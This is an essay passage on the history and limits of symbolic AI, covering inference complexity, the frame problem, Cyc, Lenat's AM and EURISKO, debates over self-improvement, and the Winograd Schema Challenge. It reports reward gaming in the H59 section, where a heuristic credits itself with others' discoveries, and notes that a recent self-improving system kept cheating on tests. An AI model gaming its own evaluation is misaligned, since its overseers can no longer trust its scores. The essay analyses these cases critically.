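Description logics, which are languages for ontologies, are in the middle of the scale. They let people define classes such as "a person whose friends are all doctors". The difficulty of inference depends heavily on the details of the language. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two very small such languages and called this difficulty "perilously sensitive" to small changes. In the smaller language, a program can quickly decide whether one class includes another. The larger one adds little more than the ability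 to qualify a relation, as in "a person whose *male* friends are all doctors", which is enough to make the hardest cases intractable.

OWL 2 DL, the description-logic version of the standard ontology language for the web, is much more expressive than either. A correct program for it will always finish eventually, but in the worst case the time grows roughly as

$$2^{2^n}$$

where $n$ is the size of the ontology. For $n = 5$ this is about four billion, and for $n = 10$ it has more than 300 digits. Many medical ontologies therefore use a restricted version without "or" and "not", in which even the worst cases are manageable.

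Full first-order logic, which allows any combination of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", is among the harder languages to reason in. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from given premises. If a statement does follow, a thorough search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may run for ever, and there is no general way to know whether more searching would find a proof. Levesque and Brachman add that switching to English would not help, because any language that can express as much has the same problem. Cyc's language can express even more, including statements about what one government wants another to fear.

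These results describe the worst case, and how much they matter depends on the task. Levesque and Brachman note that a mathematician with an open problem may be willing to let a program run for months. A robot that has to determine whether it's raining can't wait that long. Its designers could set a time limit and have the engine return "unknown" when time runs out, but then its answers would depend on the computer's speed and the search order as well as on the facts it was given.

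Doyle and Patil objected in 1991 to solving the problem by restricting languages. They argued that the restrictions remove too much for the language to suit general use, and that worst-case time is the wrong measure of a system's usefulness. Their argument is persuasive for systems that can tolerate an occasional missing answer. But it doesn't shorten the search, so someone still has to decide where the system should focus.

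### Painting a box and moving it

Reasoning about actions raises a further difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a system with two rules.

```
After Paint(x, colour):   x has that colour
After Move(x, place):     x is in that place
```

A red box is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The engine can conclude that the box is in the garden, but it can't conclude that the box is blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a box changes its colour.

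People could add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions don't change most properties, so a system with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs almost $M \times N$ of these rules just to specify what stays the same. For 100 actions and 500 properties, that is nearly 50,000 rules.

It would be much better to have one rule stating that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. The rule has to allow for exceptions nobody has thought of yet, such as moving the box into a vat of paint. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

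Researchers therefore developed logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn. In a scenario that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. Early versions of these logics allowed the expected outcome, in which Fred dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. The logics favoured outcomes with the fewest changes, and these two had equally few. Logicians fixed this fairly quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia now describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", so it is no longer a good argument against symbolic AI.

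A wider version of the problem remains open. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is, and it can ignore the temperature of the room. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot can't re-examine everything it knows after each movement, so it needs a way to pick out the relevant facts. These depend on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is bare. Programmers can write rules about relevance, but the robot then needs a way to recognise which rule fits its situation. Dreyfus thought this would lead to an endless regress of rules.

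People overlook spoons as well, so a machine doesn't need a perfect solution, but designers still have to decide where the robot should stop looking. In narrow systems they can decide this in advance. A program that checks for allergies looks only at drugs, ingredients, classes and allergy records, because its designers decided that nothing else was relevant.

### Birds fly, penguins don't

The rule that things normally stay as they are is a case of default reasoning, in which we accept a conclusion unless we have evidence against it. In the usual example, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, we learn that Tweety is a bird and conclude that she flies. If we then learn that she is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion.

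People use defaults to save effort, but defaults can make an inference engine's work harder. Before the engine applies the default that birds fly to Tweety, it has to check that nothing it knows implies that Tweety doesn't fly. That means showing that a statement can't be derived, and no procedure can always do this in first-order logic.

The exceptions also multiply. Ostriches don't fly, and neither do newly hatched chicks or birds with a broken wing. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers mostly sit down at work, but gym teachers don't, though one recovering from an injury might.

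Systems usually handle this by applying the more specific rule. All penguins are birds, so the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Cyc reasons the same way about Fred, a Spaniard from Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc prefers the conclusion that Fred speaks Basque.

This method doesn't help when neither rule is more specific. Suppose one rule lowers the dose of a drug for patients with weak kidneys, and another raises it for patients with severe infections. Some patients have both conditions, and neither group contains the other. Someone has to write a third rule for them, and that rule might conflict with a fourth. A set of 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs. Most pairs never conflict, but the number of pairs people might have to check grows much faster than the number of rules.

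Certainty can fall a lot over a long chain of defaults. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If every step relied on a separate default that holds 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Many of Cyc's steps are definitions or arithmetic, which don't fail in this way, so the true figure should be higher, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

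### McDermott's critique

Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) had worked on logic-based AI himself, but in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) he argued that the approach rested on a mistake about how people think. Its supporters, whom he called logicists, wanted to write down what people know as logical statements before working out how programs would use it. That plan makes sense only if much of thinking is deduction, and McDermott concluded that it isn't: "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions."

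In one of McDermott's examples, someone sees an empty soda cup and infers that somebody probably drank from it, although the cup doesn't logically imply this. Another example is the question of whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring. To answer it, a program must combine knowledge of wire, holes, bending and the usual size of keys, even though nobody anticipated the question.

Logicists could reply that a second body of knowledge, a "metatheory", would specify how the engine should use the first. McDermott didn't think this would make the logicist approach work. He argued that nothing useful could be said about such metatheories in general, and that if they could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all."

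Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott hadn't gone far enough. They argued that deduction can check that a step is sound but doesn't propose candidate solutions, choose between possible next steps or judge which of two answers is better. They also rejected the hope that people could simply add facts to a common store and use logic to combine them. In their experience, people find out what knowledge is missing only by running a program and comparing its behaviour with an expert's.

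A reply to McDermott survives in the computer files of McCarthy, the best-known logicist. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) argues that McDermott should have asked whether a program can usefully carry out an inference as a deduction, not whether the inference naturally is one. Someone who has never studied geometry may see at a glance that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Since Euclid, the same conclusion can be reached by deduction, which a machine can carry out. According to the notes, common-sense inferences should become deductions in the same way, although each new area would need years of work and often major inventions.

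I would expect most readers to find this half convincing.

The reply works well for geometry, where people found the right concepts long ago. It is a weaker defence of building general intelligence by deduction, because people must do the years of invention it calls for before any deduction starts. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), from the same files, says that within a model of a situation, a program can do something very like proving that a plan will work. But it concedes that setting up the model, and becoming confident that it fits the world well enough, takes other kinds of reasoning too.

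### How Cyc gets its answers

Cyc is the most serious attempt to keep a highly expressive language and still reason quickly. According to Lenat and Marcus, its team first made the mistake of looking for one fast, general method of reasoning over that language, which "probably doesn't exist". The team instead separated Cyc's knowledge from the way it computes. People state each piece of knowledge once, in the expressive language, and Cyc may also store it in other forms that suit particular kinds of question.

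Specialised programs then work on those forms. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that carry over from link to link, such as location. To check whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general engine would have to follow a chain from city to state to country and onwards. This reasoner stores all the indirect links in advance, so it looks up the answer in one step. Another reasoner solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical ones. Whichever reasoner can make progress most efficiently takes the next step, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

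Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off around 2013. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. This supports Levesque and Brachman's warning, especially since Lenat had every reason to want the general method to work. Without the prover, Cyc can also miss conclusions that follow from its stored knowledge.

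Cyc's contexts, about 10,000 of which have names, narrow the search further. Statements in a context for the year 2023 don't have to mention the date. Cyc can list several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and still conclude in its real-world context that none exist.

In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft reply to McDermott, Hewitt (1986) identified a difficulty with dividing knowledge up in this way. One small theory may imply that a nuclear plant is safe on a given day, and another that it isn't. Deduction works well inside each theory, but it can't resolve the conflict between them. Cyc handles such conflicts by collecting the arguments for and against and applying further rules about which to prefer, but people have to supply those rules too.

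Cyc's reasoners also depend on human experts. When Cyc is too slow in a new application, its staff show experts the chain of reasoning and ask how they avoid such a long one. The staff often turn the answer into a new reasoner. This is sensible engineering, but it brings back the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because people must supply methods of reasoning as well as facts.

Most of the evidence about Cyc's performance comes from its makers. Cyc's website advertises more than 25 million axioms and the ability to "quickly prove trillions" of further facts. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc can answer commonsense questions almost instantly on a laptop, but admit that it is "often not fast enough". Neither source gives the share of questions Cyc gets right, or its times on a set of questions chosen by outsiders. *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, which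 comes from outside the company, goes through examples in which a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and discusses what Cyc's research version could do with each and what held it back. These examples help diagnose Cyc's problems, but they can't establish how fast or accurate it is in general.

There is much better evidence that deduction can be fast in restricted domains. Engineers routinely use automatic solvers to check chip designs and software, on problems with a huge number of possible cases. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle a puzzle about colouring the whole numbers up to 7,825 red or blue. In about two days, on 800 processors, the solver showed that all of the more than $10^{2300}$ possible colourings break the puzzle's rule. It could do this because the problem's structure let it rule out vast numbers of colourings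 at once. The researchers had also reduced the puzzle to yes-or-no variables beforehand, so the solver never had to work out what was relevant.

### What people still have to supply

An engine that could deduce everything instantly would still lack goals. Doyle remarks that two agents with the same beliefs may be intelligent or stupid, "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations. People can write goals down in logic. In an early attempt described by Hewitt, McCarthy introduced a term `SHOULD`, so that a program could derive that it should walk to the car and then do so. But the program can derive this only if someone has given it rules about what it should do. Hewitt adds that preferences conflict. A company that wants both higher profits and a larger market share can derive that it should raise a price and also that it shouldn't.

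Deduction doesn't provide new basic concepts either. It can combine existing ones, such as defining a brother as a male sibling. In *Crystallizing Theories out of Knowledge Soup*, John Sowa separates reasoning into two phases. The first is extracting a precise theory from a messy and continuous world, and deduction can begin only after that. In the systems described so far, people did nearly all of the extraction.

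The limits of deduction make it unlikely that an inference engine would start pursuing its own aims because someone gave it more facts. But a solver without any common sense can still far exceed human ability in a domain, possibly a harmful one, once people supply the goal, the concepts and the relevant facts. A learned model might also supply these, and then we could infer little from the limits of deduction about what the combined system could do.

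## Could a rule-based system improve itself?

In the systems described so far, people supplied the concepts and rules, and the program worked out what followed. Before Cyc, Lenat wrote two programs that produced some of their own concepts or rules. AM, which he built for his doctorate in the mid-1970s, produced new mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, also produced new versions of the rules that guided its search. Such programs are the basis for the strongest objection from within symbolic AI to the claim that rule-based systems don't improve themselves. If a program made of explicit rules can keep finding better rules, that claim is false, and the program's abilities no longer depend on how fast people can write rules.

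### How AM reached the prime numbers

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, counts 115 of them, including union (merging two sets) and equality. Each concept was a record with labelled slots for information such as its definition, examples and worth, and many slots were empty at first.

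Lenat also wrote about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One recommended looking for examples of any new concept. Another recommended making a more general version of a concept that had few examples. Lenat, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), describes the agenda that connected them, a list of small tasks in order of priority, with reasons attached to each. The program repeated a short cycle:

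1. It took the task with the highest rating, such as finding a generalisation of the prime numbers.
2. It ran the heuristics that applied to that task. These could fill an empty slot, create a concept or add more tasks to the agenda.
3. Other heuristics rated any new concept. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), the rating could depend on how many examples the concept had, or on its links to concepts that already rated highly.
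4. The new ratings changed the order of the agenda, and the cycle began again.

Johnson describes how AM got from sets to prime numbers. It arrived at the natural numbers by modifying and combining its set concepts. Union led to addition, and addition led to multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication gives a number's divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. AM then produced a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. It based such statements on patterns in its examples and had no way to prove them.

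AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour. Lenat had planned to write down all the knowledge in advance and then leave the program alone. In practice, someone at the terminal could name a new concept or direct AM's attention to it, so the runs were not fully autonomous. When Lenat wrote AM's heuristics, he also already knew the mathematics it would rediscover. He later acknowledged that the heuristics might partly encode known results, though he strongly doubted it.

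After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts with one example or none, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat added heuristics to test whether AM needed better ones for its new subjects, but the share rose only slightly.

### The dispute over why AM worked

Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives a candid explanation of AM's success. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in LISP, the language in which Lenat had written AM itself. To make a new concept, it changed one of these programs and then looked for things that fitted the result. Here is one of Lenat's examples, put into English:

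```
Old definition   s is a set,  and every member of s is a set
New definition   s is a list, and every member of s is a list
```

AM had only swapped one word for another, but the new definition described something a mathematician might care about. LISP suits mathematics so well that this happened often. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke". As the program ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely made sense any more.

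Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna challenged Douglas Lenat over his program AM in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They used the program to illustrate a wider problem, that AI researchers often built large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs contained. They found AM's performance impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure".

Lenat seems to have seen a draft. In a file from October, Lenat (1982) insisted that he had described AM's control structure correctly, but conceded that some of the rules were complicated. The code contained about 150 rules, some very big, whereas he had presented 243. He also agreed that the obscure parts were central to how AM worked, because they wrote and tested tiny LISP programs. He published his reply with John Seely Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), where they attributed AM's limit to its inability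 to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

Ritchie and Hanna's complaint was largely justified, since Lenat's own explanation attributes much of AM's success to a close match between its language and its subject, rather than to the heuristics he had advertised. People had created that match before the program started, which makes AM a weaker example of open-ended discovery. Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

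### Rules that change rules

Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore. In EURISKO each heuristic was a record with slots, like the record for a prime number, so one heuristic could inspect, copy and alter another. He describes what happened to a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeded, and EURISKO put that task on an agenda.
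2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, made of conditions joined by AND. EURISKO made a copy with OR in place of AND, so that any one of the conditions was enough.
3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before.
4. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
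5. It applied each of the new heuristics only some of the time and recorded the results. The one about AND and OR became permanent, along with a variant of another.

This is self-improvement on a very small scale, because the program had become slightly better at changing itself without anyone typing in the new rule.

Lenat took about six years to get that far. At first each heuristic had two main slots, IF and THEN, and one of them often held more than a page of code. Altering that much code at once nearly always produced rubbish. Lenat's team gradually split the two slots into dozens of narrower ones, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce useful rules again. EURISKO eventually proposed some new kinds of slot itself, but people had done much of the redesign that made this possible.

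In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in roughly 500 hours. Two hundred of these were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. Lenat reports "sadly" that none of them was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

EURISKO could also edit parts of its own code. It conjectured, correctly, that one LISP test for sameness, EQ, was a stricter version of another, EQUAL. EQ was faster, so EURISKO tried replacing EQUAL with it in its own functions. This occasionally helped, but most of the substitutions introduced bugs, because the two tests don't always give the same answer.

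Lenat had also made the program's main control loop editable, originally so that EURISKO could improve it, but those edits "always resulted in bugs". This is the most telling failure in the paper because a better control loop could have sped up every later discovery, whereas a better rule for designing chips helps only with chips.

### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its tournaments, each player had an imaginary trillion credits with which to design a fleet. Lenat estimated that each ship had 50 parameters with about ten possible values, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. That gives

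$$\left(10^{50}\right)^{100} = 10^{5000}$$

ways to fill in the design sheets, far too many to try in turn. The battles themselves were tactically trivial, so the contest depended almost entirely on design, and a computer could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, covering the game's weapons, types of damage and rules. He also supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then made altered fleets, had them fight, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided the next round of alterations. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. Most human entrants brought about twenty large ships, which was the best possible fleet according to the game designers' computer model.

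EURISKO won the 1981 tournament. In a typical battle, its fleet lost 50 ships in four rounds of fire while the opponent lost 19 out of 20. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Some of what it had learned still applied, including a heuristic that the best design was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

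Many of the discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat admitted that little of this would apply to real navies. He thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

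Lenat contributed much of the result himself. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the new heuristics, deleting those he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. Over the 1,300 hours he reports, that comes to about a hundred reviews. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Posters on a technology forum have disputed several of Lenat's stories about the tournaments, including the threat to discontinue them, though they accept that he won. They suspect that a much simpler search program would have won, since few rivals had a computer that could simulate thousands of battles. A 2013 LessWrong post proposed replicating the win with publicly known techniques, which would be the right way to test this. If a plain optimiser did as well, the tournaments would be evidence about simulation but only weak evidence about self-improvement.

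### Designing chips

Lenat counted chip design as EURISKO's other main success. The aim was to find devices for microchips built in several layers, a field so new that it had few experts. The program proposed a device, worked out what it would do, and compared that with functions it had on record. It first worked with individual regions of semiconductor and quickly reinvented standard parts such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, an engineering professor at Stanford, decided this level was too low, and the team switched to describing the paths that current follows.

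The best result was a device with two inputs and two crossing paths. One path conducts if at least one input is high, and the other if at least one is low, so a single small structure computes both OR and NAND. A heuristic about symmetry led to it. Only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as the work on the fleets. Johnson mentions a less practical find, a memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

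Both successes came in fields that people had hardly explored, where a program could easily check its own proposals. Lenat drew this conclusion himself, and added that a program can't discover anything beyond the knowledge in its simulator. If the simulator contains Newton's physics, the program may rediscover Newton's laws, but it won't find Einstein's.

### Heuristic H59

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program recorded a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59's worth went up even though it had discovered nothing.

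This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another heuristic recommended deleting every machine-written heuristic. It was machine-written too, and luckily it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

Random changes, a score and write access to the records behind the score were enough to produce H59, without any intention to deceive. Because H59 was a readable rule, Lenat could work out what was wrong with it, but only after someone had become suspicious. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey that treats AM and EURISKO as forerunners, still describes reliable evaluation as a central difficulty for programs that modify themselves.

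### What the recovered code can settle

For forty years, outsiders could not check these stories because Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, three months after his death, a programmer found the code for both AM and EURISKO, with some material on Traveller, in a public archive of Stanford's old computers. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been behind a password during Lenat's lifetime.

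Another programmer soon had EURISKO running in a modern version of its original software, "with almost no changes". seveno4's code page, *EURISKO*, gives instructions for starting it but reports no results. This rules out the suspicion that there was never a real program, but it does not show that EURISKO could have designed the winning fleets, or how it would have performed without Lenat's morning reviews.

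Researchers could now test how well EURISKO performs without human selection. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) reconstructs and runs the original code of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, and proposes this as a general way to study old software. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of EURISKO. The most useful experiment would be to run it many times without human selection and compare the fleets it designs with those of a simple optimiser given the same computing time.

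### The argument over rebuilding it

In 2009, when EURISKO's code still seemed lost, a LessWrong user proposed in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* that the program be written again from Lenat's papers. The motive was scientific, since nobody had reproduced the supposed breakthrough and it might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people.

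Yudkowsky was against it, and glad that Lenat hadn't released the code. He argued that an AI must modify itself precisely to stay safe, and that this requires a precise theory of intelligence, something like today's probability theory and decision theory but more powerful. EURISKO instead combined whatever worked. He called this "a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough". He did not claim that EURISKO itself had gone that far, only that it was a first step in the wrong direction.

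Several people thought his fear was unfounded. One doubted that such work would lead to AI taking over the world soon, pointing to a respected 2005 machine-learning paper that tested its method on a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom. Another had once thought such ad hoc programs worth studying but now considered them "very likely a dead end, even for destroying the world". A third thought the fear itself was dangerous because it might discourage people from building tools that humanity needed to survive.

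Others partly supported Yudkowsky. They argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, so blind tinkering with enough computing power might do it again. They also argued that apes and humans have very similar brains but different effects on the world, so slow progress in the past may be poor evidence about the next step.

### Why the gains levelled off

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose each improvement to a program leads, on average, to $r$ further improvements. If $r$ is less than 1, the total that follows from one initial improvement, counting that one, is

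$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ the total is 2, and with $r = 0.9$ it is 10. Progress then stops until someone adds something from outside. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

Nobody measured $r$ for AM or EURISKO, but both behaved as if it were below 1. AM stopped finding good concepts. EURISKO found useful heuristics in several fields, but it did best where Lenat had supplied a simulator and kept removing its bad results, and it never improved its own control loop. According to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, people had to enter many new concepts and heuristics for every new field, which led Lenat to start Cyc.

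That record is strong evidence that EURISKO was not close to a runaway. It is weaker evidence about the whole approach, since it comes from one program running on early-1980s computers. The strength of Yudkowsky's case is that a value of $r$ just below 1 and one just above it could look much alike at first. But the phrase "far enough" weakens his case, because it means no failure along the way can refute the prediction.

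EURISKO's approach, in which hand-written heuristics rewrite one another, has not led to powerful AI, so the sceptics were right about it. But they were wrong if they took the monkey in its playroom as a guide to AI in general, because the major advances since then have come from learned models, which people also build without the precise theory Yudkowsky wanted.

His objection, however, is to self-modifying search, which a store of knowledge doesn't do. Ada's two facts and one rule won't change unless somebody edits them. To make that system resemble EURISKO, someone would have to add code that produces altered rules, a score for comparing them, and permission to save the best ones. Suppose the score were the number of simulated patients who avoid an allergic reaction. The program might delete the condition that the drug belongs to the class the patient is allergic to. The rule would then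 forbid every drug to anyone with any allergy, and it would score perfectly. A better score would also count the patients who recover, but a person would have to write it and build a medically accurate simulation.

A project that only records knowledge gives little reason to worry about self-improvement, but one that lets a program rewrite and test its own rules deserves a closer look, even if every rule is readable. Today a learned model often proposes the changes. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese review of self-improving AI, describes one such system, AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks, and hidden tests reduced their cheating but did not end it. The review found no evidence that they were better at making the next improvement.

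## What does the success of learning from data show?

Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once people had given it enough common sense. Language models learned from text without that preparation, and went much further. The best-known explanation comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

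Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, finds the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build what they know about a subject into their program.
2. The program gets better in the short term, which pleases them.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. Someone overtakes the program with a general method that uses far more computation.

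Sutton attributes this to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers, he argues, work as if the computation available to them will stay constant. If it did, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others. XCON could not benefit in this way, because people still had to write its rules.

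In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding it. The successful Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

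In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes that researchers had chosen. Neural networks that learn their own features later replaced these programs.

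None of these examples involves a store of everyday facts, and the chess program hardly learned at all. It searched using explicit rules, as did the solver that settled the puzzle about colouring numbers. Sutton's argument therefore counts against symbolic AI only where progress depends on people writing more rules and facts. Cyc is a clear case, since it grew about as fast as its staff could add to it.

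Sutton also thinks people's knowledge of things like space and objects is endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering it. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about stored answers in his parable of the adding machines, but he wanted the builders to understand the process first, whereas Sutton is content to let search and learning find it.

### Brooks's reply

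About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design was still part of AI but had moved to other places. His main example is the convolutional neural network, the standard tool for labelling images at the time. It applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that making the network learn this too would take many times more computation. People also choose the network's structure, plan its training and label its examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave out all this work.

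He also thought some networks needed more built-in knowledge. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A driver could have told the two signs apart by colour alone, since only the stop sign is red. But the colour a camera records depends heavily on the light, and the network had not learned to correct for that from tens of millions of images.

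His other objections concern the resources that learning from data requires. A person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions or billions. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and chips were improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks is right that people still design a great deal, and Sutton mentions in his essay that modern vision networks have convolution built in. They disagree about how much knowledge to build in, and what kind. Convolution builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, which applies to every object and every picture. This is a good argument for building in a few very general facts, but it gives little support to writing down millions of particular ones.

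Progress continued despite the objections about cost. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) reports more than a billion training images and more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Companies found the money and the data, though Brooks's worry that universities would be priced out still looks reasonable.

### A test that was supposed to need common sense

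The Winograd Schema Challenge was a more direct comparison of the two approaches, because its designers thought a program would need common sense to pass. Hector Levesque, co-author of the work on expressive languages and slow inference, proposed it in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair of sentences about demonstrators much like Lenat's. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the challenge, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

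In the most famous example, the test-taker reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and must say what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, so a shortcut that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right only half the time, the same as guessing. People score about 95%.

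The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by matching words. They would reject a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. These conditions made the sentences slow to write. Davis wrote about three pairs an hour, and the version researchers most often report scores on has only 273 sentences.

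The challenge ran as a competition once, in 2016. In the qualifying round, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from existing texts. The winner, a neural network, got 58% right. Most of the others used explicit knowledge, but their builders had included only the facts needed for the published examples. On new examples they did no better than chance. Since none of them had broad knowledge, the contest was a weak test of what a system like Cyc could have done.

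Language models then improved quickly. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018. Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019. By that November, another team had reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a language model given extra training on similar sentences.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Some evidence supports his warning. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word association is enough to find the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the reader must say what needs to be repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

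Those sentences can't explain the whole result, though. A score of 90.1% means about 246 correct answers. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 easy sentences right, it must have answered about 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

Elazar and colleagues raised a more serious doubt in 2021, arguing that the scoring was too lenient, that other unintended clues remained, and that knowledge had leaked in from the models' huge training sets. When they corrected for these problems, scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but note that it concerned models trained specifically for the task and did not cover the later successes of models without that training. They conclude that they were wrong to assume a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A model might use the fact that large things don't fit in small ones to decide whether "it" means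 a trophy or a suitcase, but be unable to use that fact when packing a suitcase.

Lenat's case for writing common sense by hand fails, because either the models got common sense from text or the sentences could be solved without it.

### Common-sense tests in 2026

Later tests have followed the same course. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as solved when some model scores at least 80%. Most solved benchmarks test common sense and logic, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Models often score lower on a new test meant to be harder, either because it is harder or because the older questions were in their training data.

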